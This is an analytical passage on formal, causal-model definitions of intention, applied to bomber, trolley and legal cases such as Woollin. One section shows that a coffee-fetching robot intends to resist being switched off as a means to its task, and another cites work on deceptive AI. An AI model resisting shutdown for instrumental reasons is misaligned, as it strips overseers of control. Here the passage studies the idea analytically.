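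Ashton suggests either testing sets or simplifying the diagram by grouping events that have the same causes and utilities of the same sign. With the two payments merged into one worth 200, forbidding it makes the owner go shopping, as it should. But grouping does not help with the man who is about to blow up ten people, because the two benefits have different causes. The five live because the trolley leaves the main track, and the ten live because the man dies. Testing sets handles both cases but takes more work. A diagram with 20 nodes needs only 20 tests if each node is tested alone, but it has more than a million possible sets.

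### Choosing the best foreseen outcome

The rule for finding the best foreseen outcome goes wrong when everything that might happen is bad. Suppose that a flood will cost a farmer three fields unless she opens a sluice. If she opens it, she will lose one field with probability 0.9 and five with probability 0.1. Her expected loss is then 1.4 fields, so she opens it. The products of utility and probability are

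$$-1 \times 0.9 = -0.9 \quad\text{and}\quad -5 \times 0.1 = -0.5.$$

The second is larger, so her "best foreseen outcome" is losing five fields, which is the worse and less likely outcome.

The procedure tests only the values that appear in the best foreseen outcome. If losing five fields were impossible, she would still open the sluice, so she doesn't intend that loss. The procedure never tests the loss of one field, although keeping the damage that low is her only reason for opening the sluice.

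The 2015 paper has the same formula, and the thesis repeats it, so the mistake did not start with Ashton. The 2015 experiment could not reveal the problem because, in its stories, throwing the switch had only one possible result.

The rule can also fail when the outcomes are good, because it depends on where the modeller puts the zero of the utility scale. Adding the same amount to every outcome never changes which choice is best, but it can change which product of utility and probability is largest. Suppose the owner whose bomb has a 1.5 per cent chance of exploding also has a pension worth 10 to him whatever he does. The product for an explosion is now 100 × 0.015 = 1.5, and the product for a dud is 10 × 0.985 = 9.85, so his best foreseen outcome is a dud and no insurance money. If the modeller removes that outcome by requiring the insurer to pay, he gets the money either way and goes shopping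 instead of planting the bomb, so under the procedure he counts as having planted it with the intention of not being paid.

One repair is to choose the outcome with the highest utility among those the policy might produce, and to use probability only to exclude impossible ones. The farmer's best foreseen outcome is then to lose one field, and the owner's is an explosion, with or without a pension. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner have a similar rule in their own definition. They admit that it sounds odd to say that someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win the jackpot, and that "hopes" would be a better word. Ashton objects that an agent may be satisfied with a good outcome that is not the best.

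Remote possibilities can also easily make the repaired rule fail. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that the rain stops after the farmer opens the sluice and she loses nothing. Saving all her fields is then her best foreseen outcome. She would open the sluice even without that chance, so this outcome is not intended, and the procedure again never tests the loss of one field.

It seems better to test every value the policy might produce, rather than a single foreseen outcome. A value would count as intended if forbidding it both changed the best policy and lowered the best expected utility, which is the measure Ashton already uses for decisions. If the farmer could not keep her loss to one field, she would do nothing and lose three, so she intends the smaller loss. If the insurer could not pay, the owner of the bad bomb would go shopping and his expected utility would fall from 1.35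 to 1, so he intends to be paid. If the insurer had to pay, the owner would also go shopping, but he would be better off, so he does not intend to go unpaid.

This version still has to allow for sets of values. Suppose that if the farmer opens the sluice, she loses one field with probability 0.45, two with probability 0.45, and five otherwise. If a loss of one became a loss of two, her expected loss would be 2.3 fields, and if a loss of two became a loss of one, it would be 1.4. She would still open the sluice in either case, so neither loss counts as intended by itself. She intends to lose no more than two fields, and the test detects this only if the modeller forbids both values together.

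## Testing intention by guaranteeing an outcome

Under the guarantee test, an outcome is intended if another choice would be as good for the agent were the outcome guaranteed under that choice. The removal test instead supposes that the outcome cannot happen. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner mention a case of each kind when they discuss what it means for an act to have no effect on an outcome. A bomb makes no difference to whether a man dies if he is wearing a bomb-proof vest, which corresponds to the removal test, or if he is about to die of a heart attack, which corresponds to the guarantee test.

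Ward and colleagues give a gentler example. Alice waters her plants, and they grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would not water them, so she waters them to make them grow.

### The inequality

Suppose that an agent has chosen action $a$. Let $R$ be the reference set, which contains the alternatives that the modeller compares with $a$, and let $Y$ be a set of variables. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's condition is

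$$\sum_{\varepsilon} P(\varepsilon)\,U_a(\varepsilon)\;\le\;\max_{a'\in R}\;\sum_{\varepsilon} P(\varepsilon)\,U_{a',\,Y_a}(\varepsilon).$$

The left side is the expected utility of the chosen action $a$. The right side is the highest expected utility the agent could get from an alternative $a'$ if, in every setting $\varepsilon$, the variables in $Y$ kept the values they would have had under $a$. Variables downstream of $Y$ depend on those values, and all other variables depend on $a'$. If the inequality holds, the agent no longer has a reason to prefer $a$ once the variables in $Y$ are guaranteed to take those values.

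For the plane owner with a reliable bomb, planting is worth 90 and the only alternative is shopping.

| What is guaranteed | Worth of shopping | At least 90? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | No |
| The payment | 101 | Yes |
| The explosion | 91 | Yes |
| The deaths | −9 | No |

If the owner could go shopping and still get the insurance money, he would have no reason to use the bomb. Guaranteeing the explosion also brings about the payment and the deaths, because the explosion causes both, so shopping is then worth 100 − 10 + 1. Guaranteeing the deaths makes shopping less attractive. The payment and the explosion therefore pass the test for intention, but the deaths do not.

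The removal test gives the same results here. Planting is worth 89 more than shopping. Removing the payment would lower the worth of planting by 100, and guaranteeing it would raise the worth of shopping by 100, so either change would make shopping the better choice. The two tests can disagree when the value of one outcome depends on another.

With two insurance policies of 100 each, planting is worth 190. Shopping is worth 101 if one payment is guaranteed, which is not enough to change the owner's mind, and 201 if both are. He therefore intends the two payments together. The same test works for the trolley case in which the man on the side track is about to blow up ten people. Throwing the switch is worth 13.9. Doing nothing would be worth 9 if the man were guaranteed to die, 5 if the five on the main track were guaranteed to live, and 14 if both were guaranteed. The agent therefore intends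 both to kill the man and to save the five.

### Minimal sets

When the test allows sets of variables, a set can satisfy the inequality even if it includes a side effect. Guaranteeing the payment and the deaths together makes shopping worth 91, which satisfies the inequality even though the deaths don't help satisfy it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore require the set to be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it satisfies the inequality. The payment and the deaths are not a minimal set, because the payment alone satisfies the inequality by making shopping worth 101. An agent intends to affect a variable if the variable belongs to at least one minimal set.

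Ashton restates this requirement in a way that changes the result. When testing a variable, he checks only those smaller sets "which also contain" it. To test the deaths, we would start with the payment and the deaths together, worth 91, and check only the deaths alone, worth −9. Since that smaller set fails, the pair would count as minimal, and the owner would count as intending to kill the passengers.

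The original definition settles the matter, because it covers "all strict subsets" and doesn't exempt those that leave out the tested variable. The condition's purpose also requires including those subsets. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of Louis, who bombs a lunch to kill Rufus, with Sibella's death as an unfortunate by-product. They introduce minimality so that Louis doesn't count as intending to affect both. Ashton concludes that the plane owner did not directly intend the deaths, which follows from the original wording but not from his own.

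A single choice can have several minimal sets. The payment and the explosion are each enough alone, so each is a minimal set and no minimal set contains both. Oddly, the definition therefore implies that the owner intends to affect the payment and intends to affect the explosion, but does not intend to affect the two as a pair. The modeller can avoid this by testing one variable at a time.

Minimality can also exclude an outcome that is plainly a reason for acting. In an example that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner credit to Sander Beckers, a student studies to get good grades, which will get her a job. The grades and the job are each worth 10 to her, and studying costs 1, so studying is worth 19. If the job is guaranteed, not studying is worth only 10. If the grades are guaranteed, not studying is worth 20, because the job follows from the grades. The set containing only the grades is therefore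 minimal, and no minimal set contains the job.

Their remedy is to add a node for the sense of accomplishment that good grades give her, and to move the value of the grades to that node. Guaranteeing either accomplishment or the job alone makes not studying worth 10, and guaranteeing both makes it worth 20. Accomplishment and the job now form a minimal set, so the job counts as intended. The remedy works, but whether she intends to get a job shouldn't depend on whether the modeller included a separate node for accomplishment.

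Searching for minimal sets can also take a long time. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conjecture that, in general, deciding whether an agent intends an outcome is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a class that computer scientists believe contains harder problems than NP does. But people usually act for only a few reasons, and if the modeller considers only sets up to a fixed size, the time needed grows polynomially with the number of variables and actions.

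### From a variable to a value

An agent may intend to affect a variable without intending the value it takes. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a doctor removes part of a patient's lung because nothing else could cure the cancer, and the patient dies from the operation. The doctor intended to affect whether the patient lived but did not intend the death.

They therefore add a second definition. An agent intends to *bring about* the value $o$ of a variable $O$ by doing $a$ if three conditions hold:

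- the agent intends to affect $O$ by doing $a$;
- $a$ produces $o$ in at least one setting with nonzero probability;
- no other value that $a$ might produce has a higher expected utility than $o$.

To check the third condition, the modeller fixes $O$ at each possible value in turn, in all settings, and compares the results. Survival is better than death, so the doctor intends survival.

The definition also handles the bomb with a 1.5 per cent chance of exploding. Guaranteeing the payment here means that the insurer pays only when the bomb would have worked, even though the owner went shopping. Shopping is then worth 0.015 × 100 + 1 = 2.5, more than the 1.35 from planting the bomb, so the owner intends to affect the payment. Being paid is better than not, so he intends to be paid.

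Requiring an intended value to be the best possible one is too strict. Suppose the insurer normally pays 100 but, one time in a thousand, pays 120 by mistake. Under the definition, the owner intends to be paid 120 and does not intend to be paid 100, although he planted the bomb to get the ordinary payment. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, who prefer the word "hopes" for uncertain results, suggest that it may then make sense to include all reasonably good outcomes, such as ten years of remission for a cancer patient. They do not explain how to decide which outcomes are reasonably good. Ward and colleagues add that the best value may be one the agent cannot influence, as with the sleeping user of their recommender system.

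Another objection, which Ashton raises, is that the definition needs a utility even for impossible combinations of values. The figure of 101, for instance, depends on what the owner would think of being paid for a plane that did not explode. Consider two utility functions:

$$U = 100\,I - 10K + (1-B), \qquad U' = 100\,I\,E - 10K + (1-B).$$

They differ only when the insurer pays without an explosion, so they agree about everything the owner could actually bring about and recommend the same choices. But they give different results under the guarantee test. With $U'$, shopping with the payment guaranteed is worth only 1. The explosion still passes at 91, and no minimal set contains the payment. The owner would then intend to blow up the plane but not to collect the insurance. (The removal test would still count the payment as intended, since planting the bomb without being paid is worth −10.)

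The owner would presumably be delighted to receive the money without losing his plane, so $U$ seems to describe him better. But this judgment relies on knowing what he would want in a situation he has never faced. We cannot learn this from his choices in the original problem, however often he repeats them. Someone who learns an agent's utilities only from such choices could pick either function, and the two lead to opposite conclusions about the payment. In an influence diagram, $U'$ needs an extra arrow from the explosion to the utility node for the payment, but the modeller cannot tell from those choices whether to draw it.

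### Intention in games

Hammond and colleagues adapt the definition to structural causal games, which resemble structural causal influence models but have several agents, each with its own decisions and utilities. The conditions for intending a value are the same, with expected utilities calculated for one agent given every agent's policy. If that agent decided differently, the others would keep their policies but might still react to what they observe.

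In one example, robot one can move quickly at the risk of breaking something, and robot two patrols if it sees robot one moving quickly. Patrolling obstructs robot one and reduces its utility to 0. The test for whether robot two intends this is to find a minimal set of variables whose outcomes, if guaranteed, would remove its reason to patrol. Guaranteeing robot two's own utility is enough, so by this test robot two does not intend to obstruct robot one.

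The conclusion is correct, but the argument needs one more step. Guaranteeing an agent's own utility always satisfies the inequality, but there may be other minimal sets. Guaranteeing the plane owner's total utility would also satisfy it, and this doesn't show that he has no intention of being paid. In the robots' case, the conclusion holds because robot one's utility has no effect on anything that robot two values. Guaranteeing it can never make robot two's alternatives more attractive, so it can't belong to any minimal set.

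### Guarantees in chosen settings

Ward and colleagues keep the idea of the inequality but no longer require a best value. Their main change is to let the modeller guarantee a variable in some settings but not others. For each variable $Y$ in the set $\mathbf{Y}$, the modeller chooses a set of settings $w^Y$ in which $Y$ takes the value it would have had under the agent's policy $\pi$. In all other settings, $Y$ follows its usual function. They call this a contextual intervention.

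Let $W$ stand for all the chosen sets of settings. The agent intentionally causes the value that a variable $O$ takes in setting $\varepsilon$ if:

- $O$ belongs to $\mathbf{Y}$, and $\varepsilon$ belongs to $w^O$;
- for some alternative policy $\hat\pi$ in the reference set,

$$\sum_{\varepsilon'} P(\varepsilon')\,U_\pi(\varepsilon')\;\le\;\sum_{\varepsilon'} P(\varepsilon')\,U_{\hat\pi,\;\mathbf{Y}_\pi|W}(\varepsilon');$$

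- the inequality fails for any smaller choice of variables or settings.

The definition also covers intending several values at once. All the variables must then belong to the same $\mathbf{Y}$, and $\varepsilon$ must belong to the chosen settings of each.

For the owner of the unreliable bomb, planting is worth 1.35 and shopping is worth 1, so guarantees must add at least 0.35 to the value of shopping. Guaranteeing the payment in the setting where the bomb works adds 0.015 × 100 = 1.5, which is enough. In the setting where the bomb fails, he goes unpaid either way, so a guarantee there adds nothing and minimality excludes it. He therefore intentionally causes the payment when the bomb works, and he never intentionally causes himself to go unpaid. Guaranteeing the explosion in the working setting adds 1.35, which is also enough. Guaranteeing the deaths there subtracts 0.15, so it does not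 make up the difference.

The definition also copes well with the farmer who may lose one, two or five fields if she opens the sluice. Her expected loss is 1.85 fields, against three if she does nothing, so guarantees must fill a gap of 1.15. Suppose that the modeller guarantees her loss only in chosen settings:

| Setting | Change from losing three fields | Contribution to expected utility |
|---|---|---|
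| She loses one field | +2 | 0.45 × 2 = 0.90 |
| She loses two fields | +1 | 0.45 × 1 = 0.45 |
| She loses five fields | −2 | 0.10 × −2 = −0.20 |

Neither positive contribution fills the gap alone, but together they do, adding up to 1.35. The minimal set therefore contains the settings in which she loses one or two fields, but not the one in which she loses five. This fits her reason for opening the sluice, which was to lose fewer than three. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's second definition would count only the loss of one field as intended, because that is the best value she might get.

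The extra precision makes the search harder. With ten settings, the modeller can choose the settings for a single variable in 1,024 ways, and must consider combinations of these choices for every set of variables.

### From intention to causation

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. They use Halpern's definition of an actual cause. A decision $d$ is an actual cause of an outcome $o$ in a setting if both occur there and if changing the decision would change the outcome, possibly with some other variables held at their actual values. (The definition also requires the cause to contain nothing superfluous, which is automatic for a single decision.)

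The proof compares the agent's policy with the alternative that satisfies the inequality. The two must lead to different outcomes in the setting in question. If they led to the same outcome, guaranteeing it there would make no difference, so the modeller could drop that setting, and the chosen settings would not be minimal. Changing the decision would therefore have changed the outcome, so the decision was an actual cause of it.

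One step in the argument does not always hold, because guaranteeing the outcome may make a difference even if both policies lead to the same outcome. The difference may depend on what else the modeller has guaranteed, as when the gunman's younger brother is his backup and the modeller guarantees that the brother stays idle.

A small change to the proof saves the theorem. In addition to changing the decision, the repaired proof also holds the other guaranteed variables at the values they actually had in that setting. If the outcome still did not change, the guarantee would be unnecessary and minimality would fail, so the outcome must change. The repaired proof does not support the corollary about fixed outcomes.

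The theorem works in only one direction. The plane owner's decision is also an actual cause of the deaths, but the deaths fail the guarantee test.

### When two options tie

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's inequality compares the chosen action with the best alternative in the reference set. If that alternative is equally good, as when the owner could have put the same bomb in the cabin, the inequality holds even when no outcome is guaranteed. The only minimal set is then empty, so the agent counts as intending no outcome.

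Ward and colleagues require only that *some* alternative satisfy the inequality. Their wording leaves unclear whether smaller sets must fail for that same alternative or for every alternative. If they must fail for every alternative, a tie still eliminates all intentions. If they must fail only for the same alternative, the cabin bomb no longer prevents the payment from counting as intended by the owner, because shopping becomes good enough only when the payment is guaranteed.

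Their recommender example requires this more generous reading, because showing addictive content and matching the user's preference both have a utility of 1. Ward and colleagues still say that the system intentionally causes the user to watch when it recommends addictive content. If the alternative is matching the user's preference, that policy needs no guarantee to do as well, so the comparison reveals no intention. If the alternative is always recommending comedy, which has a utility of 0.5, the system intentionally causes only drama fans to watch, since comedy fans would watch anyway. If the alternative is always recommending the genre the user doesn't prefer, which has a utility of 0, the system intentionally causes both groups to watch. Several of their proofs also refer to intention "with respect to" a particular alternative.

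Allowing any alternative can also matter when no options are tied. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. Another job would pay the same and please his parents instead. He values the money at 5, impressing his girlfriend at 3, pleasing his parents at 2 and the effort of either job at −1. The job he takes is therefore worth 7, the other job 6 and no job 0.

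If both alternatives are in the reference set, guaranteeing that he impresses his girlfriend makes the other job worth 9. Under the best-alternative rule, he intends only to impress her, because the other job would pay the same. If the comparison is with having no job, he also intends to get the money, because having no job would be worth 5 with the money guaranteed, 3 with his girlfriend impressed and 8 with both. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, he intends both only if the modeller leaves the other job out of the reference set. Under the generous reading of Ward and colleagues' definition, the modeller can keep both alternatives. The choice of reference set then matters in a different way, because adding an alternative can only add intentions.

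### A payment by a rare route

Letting the modeller choose settings creates a new problem that Ward and colleagues do not discuss. The following calculation, which is not theirs, applies their definition to the unreliable bomb.

Suppose the bomb can explode in two ways. With probability 0.0149, its timer works. With probability 0.0001, the timer fails but turbulence sets the bomb off. The total probability of an explosion is still 1.5 per cent, and the insurer pays in either case. Planting the bomb is worth 1.35 and shopping is worth 1, so the gap is still 0.35.

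| Settings in which the payment is guaranteed | Added to the worth of shopping | Fills the gap of 0.35? | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The timer works | 1.49 | Yes | Yes |
| Turbulence sets the bomb off | 0.01 | No | No |
| Both | 1.50 | Yes | No |

Guaranteeing the payment in the timer setting is enough, so no minimal set can also guarantee it in the turbulence setting. A guarantee in the turbulence setting alone is far too small. Guaranteeing other outcomes as well does not help, because any that could make up the shortfall would already do so in the timer setting alone. So if turbulence sets off the bomb, the owner does not intentionally cause the insurer to pay him, even though he planted the bomb to be paid and was paid because of it.

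The definition excludes the payment because of how much the shopping trip is worth, though one might defend the result by saying that the owner never planned for turbulence. If the trip were worth 1.345 instead of 1, the gap would be only 0.005, and the 0.01 from the turbulence setting would fill it by itself. The payment would then count as intentional by either route. How much the owner enjoys shopping affects whether he should bother with the bomb, but not whether a payment caused by turbulence was part of his aim.

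The result also depends on how finely the modeller divides the settings. Suppose the timer might go off at any of 149 equally likely seconds, and the modeller treats each as a separate setting. Each has a probability of 0.0001, the same as the turbulence setting, so guaranteeing the payment in any one of the 150 settings adds 0.01. Any 35 of them fill the gap exactly, and any 34 fall short. The turbulence setting belongs to many of these minimal sets, so the payment by that route now counts as intentional, even though nothing about the owner or his bomb has changed.

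The same feature can exclude a whole variable. Suppose a gambler has an even chance of winning a bet. Winning is worth 20 to him and losing is worth −12. Betting also earns him a voucher worth 3, and getting to the racetrack is worth −1. Betting is therefore worth 10 − 6 + 3 − 1 = 6, and staying at home is worth 0. Staying at home would be worth 4 if the result of the bet, win or lose, were guaranteed, 3 if the voucher were guaranteed, and 7 if both were. Only guaranteeing both makes staying at home better than betting, so he intends to affect both the bet and the voucher under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's first definition.

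But if the modeller guarantees the result only when he wins, staying at home is worth 10, which more than fills the gap, so no minimal set includes the voucher. The example contradicts Ward and colleagues' proposition that anyone who intends to affect a variable in the 2018 sense also intentionally causes at least one of its values. In their proof, they start with guarantees in every setting and remove settings until they can remove no more. They overlook the possibility that removing the settings where the gambler loses makes the voucher unnecessary.

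A modest change would solve the problem of the rare route. A value could count as an aim of the agent's policy if the agent intentionally causes it in at least one setting. The agent would then bring about that value intentionally in any setting where its decision actually causes it. The owner aims at the payment because of the timer, so he also brings it about intentionally when turbulence sets off the bomb he planted. The recommender does not intentionally cause a sleeping user to watch, because its recommendation has no effect on that user. If the bomb fails, the owner still had the aim, as the law of attempts requires. The change would not restore the gambler's voucher, which is not intended in any setting.

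### Later uses of the definition

As of October 2026, there seems to be no published correction of Ward and colleagues' definition, or reply to it on these points. The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) lists their work among recent contributions but describes consensus on a formal definition of intention as an open problem. It also notes that Yoav Shoham and Kevin Leyton-Brown called the attempt to find such a definition "the road to hell" in their textbook on multiagent systems.

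*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts the definition to separate deception from accidentally misleading someone. Applied to the design of an algorithm, an outcome is intentional if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's architecture. The paper's practical test is simpler than the original: an outcome was intentional if the agent would have chosen differently had that outcome been guaranteed. This version leaves out sets of outcomes, so it fails for the owner with two insurance policies. He would still plant the bomb if only one payment were guaranteed, so neither payment would count as intentional.

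## Means, side effects and oblique intent

The plane owner would prefer to collect the insurance and keep his plane. He wants the explosion only because the insurer will not pay without one, but it still counts as intended under both the removal test and the guarantee test. The same is true of means in English law. In *R v Smith* (1960), a man bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption, and the court held that he had nonetheless intended to corrupt a public official. Ashton cites the case for the rule that people directly intend whatever they must bring about to reach their goal.

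Michael Bratman's theory of planning suggests why. Someone who intends to be in London by noon, and believes that only the nine o'clock train will get them there, is irrational if they do not also intend to catch that train. Bratman calls this requirement means-end coherence. It tells people how they ought to plan, so a muddled traveller can break it by intending to arrive and never settling on a train. Ashton makes it part of a definition instead. An agent directly intends a result $X=x$ by doing $a$ if:

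- it directly intends some other result $Y=y$, through a course of action that includes $a$;
- $a$ causes $X=x$;
- $X=x$ is necessary for $Y=y$.

A means must be causally necessary for its end, not merely present whenever the end occurs. The explosion causes both the passengers' deaths and the insurance payment, so the insurer never pays unless the passengers die. But the deaths are not a means to the money, since an intervention that saved the passengers would not stop the payment. A means must therefore lie on a directed path from the decision to the end. In his paper on the plane bomber, Ashton notes that under this rule, an unbroken chain of intended nodes would lead from the act to every intended goal, which might make the analysis quicker.

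The condition is too strict when an agent has a backup means to the same end. If the owner fits two detonators and either would set off the bomb, neither is necessary for the payment, so the condition does not count him as intending either one to fire. The guarantee test correctly counts him as intending the first to fire, because if it were certain to fire, the plane would explode and shopping would be worth 91, more than the 90 from planting.

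Ward and colleagues use the example of a robot that fetches coffee to illustrate means. The robot has to acquire beans, operate an espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it has finished. They say it intends all three steps, because if any one were guaranteed, the robot could leave that step out. Suppose the coffee is worth 10 and each step subtracts 1 for effort, so the whole plan is worth 7. If the robot didn't acquire beans, it would normally waste the other two steps and get no coffee, for a total of −2. If the beans were guaranteed, leaving out that step would be worth 8, more than the full plan.

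The result also holds for a different reference set, in which the robot's only alternative is to do nothing. Guaranteeing one or two of the steps is then useless, because there is still no coffee. Guaranteeing all three makes doing nothing worth 10, so the three steps form a minimal set and the robot intends them together. The robot therefore intends to stay switched on for the same reason it intends to get the beans, even if nobody gives it a separate goal of staying on.

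### Foreseen side effects in the law

Whether something is a side effect depends on what the agent was trying to do. Some hay fever tablets cause drowsiness, which is a side effect for a driver treating hay fever but the desired effect for someone taking them to sleep. In *Defining and Identifying the Legal Culpability of Side Effects Using Causal Graphs* (2022), Ashton starts from the medical idea of a side effect and argues that an algorithm can have side effects only once its purpose is known. Ashton also warns computer scientists that calling a harm a side effect tacitly lowers responsibility for it.

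Criminal law often requires that a defendant foresaw a side effect as virtually certain before it can count as intended. The leading English case is *R v Woollin* (1998). Woollin lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, and the baby died. The prosecution did not claim that he wanted to kill or seriously injure the child. The trial judge told the jury that they could find intent if Woollin had realised there was a substantial risk of serious injury. The House of Lords thought this blurred the line between intention and recklessness, and replaced his murder conviction with one for manslaughter. They held that in such a case a jury may find intent only if death or serious injury was a virtual certainty, barring some unforeseen intervention, and the defendant appreciated that it was.

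Strictly, this is a rule about when juries may *not* find intent. In *R v Matthews and Alleyne* (2003), the defendants had thrown a young man who could not swim off a bridge into a river. The Court of Appeal said that a jury may find intent from foresight of a virtually certain death, but that such foresight is not automatically intent. It saw little difference between the two on those facts. A formula that treats such foresight as sufficient for intent is therefore slightly harsher than the English cases.

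The *Woollin* test also depends on how likely the result was given what the defendant did, so the owner of the unreliable bomb would not count as intending the deaths, because he knows that the passengers will probably land safely. The Law Commission's wording covers a result that the defendant knows would occur "in the ordinary course of events if he were to succeed" in causing something else. This includes the deaths, since the owner knows that everyone on board will die if his plan succeeds. Ashton dates the wording to 1993, and it reappears in a draft bill attached to the 2015 report.

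The Model Penal Code, a model statute that many American states have partly adopted, instead distinguishes purpose from knowledge. A person acts *purposely* towards a result if causing it is their "conscious object", and *knowingly* if they are aware that their conduct is practically certain to cause it. Knowledge ranks just below purpose in seriousness. The Code's definition of knowledge does not cover results that are certain only if the plan succeeds, so the owner of the unreliable bomb does not knowingly kill anyone. If the bomb went off, a prosecutor could still charge him with murder, because the Code counts killings that show extreme indifference to life as murder. If it did not go off, attempted murder would be hard to prove, because the Code requires either a purpose to kill or a belief that death will follow.

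Ashton follows the Law Commission in fixing intent at the moment of acting, so an owner whose bomb turns out to be a dud has attempted murder just as much as one whose bomb explodes. He says the same of an owner who unknowingly bought a fake bomb from the police, provided the owner thinks it might work.

### Ashton's two conditions

In an influence diagram, Ashton defines oblique intent relative to a threshold $C$ between 0 and 1. Suppose that an agent follows policy $\pi$ and intends some outcome $Z=z$. A separate outcome $Y=y$ is obliquely intended with confidence $C$ if either

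$$P_\pi(Y=y) > C \qquad\text{or}\qquad P_\pi(Y=y \mid Z=z) > C.$$

The first condition resembles *Woollin* and the second resembles the Law Commission's wording. With the unreliable bomb, the probability of the deaths is 0.015 given the act and 1 given the payment. The deaths meet only the second condition, and they do so for any value of $C$.

(Ashton actually writes the first condition as a product of probabilities for the outcome and its ancestors, without adding up over the different values that the ancestors might take. If a death was certain but had two equally likely causes, each product would be only one half. His parallel definition for structural models adds up over settings, so that is presumably what he means here too.)

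Neither condition refers to the agent's utilities. To apply the first, a court needs to know only that the agent intended *something*, which Ashton regards as a practical advantage when an algorithm's aims are obscure. The second requires the court to identify an intended outcome, and the result can depend on which one it picks. Suppose there is also a 10 per cent chance that thieves will take the plane before the flight, in which case the insurer will pay for the theft. The probability of payment is now 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.015 = 0.1135, and the probability of payment with the passengers dead is 0.0135. Given the payment, the chance that they died is therefore about 12 per cent, far below any sensible threshold. But the owner also intends the explosion, as a means, and given an explosion the deaths are certain. Oblique intent therefore needs the rule about means to cover everything that the Law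 Commission's wording was meant to cover.

Ashton does not say how high $C$ should be. "Virtual certainty" suggests something like 0.99, but even a very high threshold gives odd results for a policy that an agent applies thousands of times. Suppose that each flight by a delivery drone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of injuring somebody. Over 5,000 flights the chance of at least one injury is

$$1 - 0.999^{5000} \approx 0.993.$$

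If the modeller draws a node for "somebody is injured", the drone's policy obliquely intends that outcome, even though the probability of injury on any single flight is far below the threshold. The same is true of anyone who builds enough tall buildings or long roads. The legal scholar Kenneth Simons, who discusses such cases in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012), thinks that knowing a large activity will hurt someone is usually much less culpable than knowing an act will hurt a particular person. Ashton's formula can express this difference only through the modeller's choice of nodes.

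Under this definition, an agent that was trying to prevent a harm does not obliquely intend it. In Ashton's structural version, a side effect cannot be an outcome of a variable that the agent directly intends to affect. The robotic surgeon intends its patient's survival, so it does not obliquely intend the patient's death, however likely that death was.

### The implicit-aim clause

Ashton's 2021 definition of direct intent undermines the distinction that these conditions rely on. It covers the results an agent desires, but it also treats the agent as implicitly aiming at a result if the agent thinks some alternative would have been less likely to cause it.

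The passengers' deaths meet every part of this definition. The owner has an alternative, he can find out whether the passengers died, and he foresees that the bomb might kill them. Even with the unreliable bomb, planting it gives them a 1.5 per cent chance of dying in an explosion, while shopping gives them none. He therefore implicitly aims at their deaths and directly intends them. In discussing this example, Ashton says that implicit aim is "trivially satisfied" for the destruction of the plane, but he treats the deaths under oblique intent without applying the clause to them.

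The clause has the same effect in a case that Ashton takes from the criminal lawyer Glanville Williams, in which a patient has a rotten tooth pulled. The patient wants the toothache to end and expects the extraction to hurt. Ashton classifies the pain as obliquely intended, but under his own definition the patient directly intends it, because the patient could have stayed at home, where the pain of an extraction was less likely.

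The clause leaves almost nothing for oblique intent to cover. A foreseen side effect falls outside direct intent only if no alternative would have made it less likely, and an agent seems least to blame for side effects of that kind, such as the death of the child in the burning building. The clause also sets no minimum probability. A one-in-a-million risk is enough if some alternative carried a smaller one, so recklessness, and much ordinarily cautious conduct, counts as the most serious kind of intent.

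Ashton anticipates the objection that the clause is too strong, and replies that it reflects "what courts actually do". Courts cannot observe a defendant's intentions directly, so they infer the aim from the act. If someone of sound mind points a gun they know is loaded at another person's head and fires, it is reasonable to conclude that they meant harm. *The Phantom Agent*, a law article on artificial intentionality, gives this defence some support, arguing that legal intent has never been a simple report on inner mental states and that the law routinely infers or imputes it.

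The gun example is persuasive because the shooter has no other apparent reason to fire. The plane owner has an obvious one, the insurance money, and the patient wants relief from a toothache. Courts treat the act as evidence and ask which aim best explains it, but Ashton's clause skips that step. English law once had a similar rule. In *DPP v Smith* (1961), the House of Lords held that a person intends the natural and probable consequences of an act, judged by what a reasonable person would have foreseen. Parliament reversed this in 1967 by providing that a jury is not bound to infer intent merely because a result was natural and probable. Ashton's clause is less severe in one respect, since it uses the agent's own estimates, but it still makes the inference automatic.

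The defence is also weakest for algorithms, the agents that interest Ashton most. He quotes the trial judge in *R v Moloney*, who told the jury that they could not take the top off a man's head and look inside, but notes that people can look inside an algorithm. If so, there is less need to guess its aims from what it did.

The 2022 version removes the problem by requiring that the agent "aims or desires" the result. If an agent's desires are hard to identify, the result counts as an aim if the agent would have acted differently had the action been unable to produce it. This is the removal test again. The owner would still plant a bomb that could not hurt anyone, and the patient would still accept a painless extraction, so neither the deaths nor the pain is directly intended. A later passage in the 2022 text still refers to the implicit-aim clause, which this version omits.

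### How close can a side effect be?

Much of the philosophical interest in side effects comes from the doctrine of double effect, usually traced to Thomas Aquinas. Roughly, the doctrine permits people to cause some harms as foreseen side effects of pursuing a sufficiently important good, even though causing the same harms as a means to that good would be wrong. The doctrine therefore gives people a motive to describe their means as narrowly as possible.

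In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), Philippa Foot discusses a party of cavers trapped by rising water because a fat man is stuck in the only exit. They have dynamite. Foot thought it would be ridiculous for them to say that they intend only to blow him to pieces and that his death is a side effect, because the two events are too close together. The difficulty of specifying how close two events must be for intending one to count as intending the other is known as the closeness problem.

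The plane owner can similarly say that he needs the explosion but has no use for the deaths. In the original diagram this is correct, because *E* and *K* are separate nodes. But suppose the modeller merges them into a single node, "the plane explodes and kills everyone aboard", as with hitting and killing the man on the loop track. This node leads to the payment and also contributes −10. If that outcome were impossible, planting the bomb would be worth 0 and the owner would go shopping. If it were guaranteed, shopping would be worth 91, compared with 90 for planting. Under both tests he now intends to blow up the plane and kill everyone aboard. The two diagrams give the same expected utility for each choice, so his behaviour in the original situation can't show which is right.

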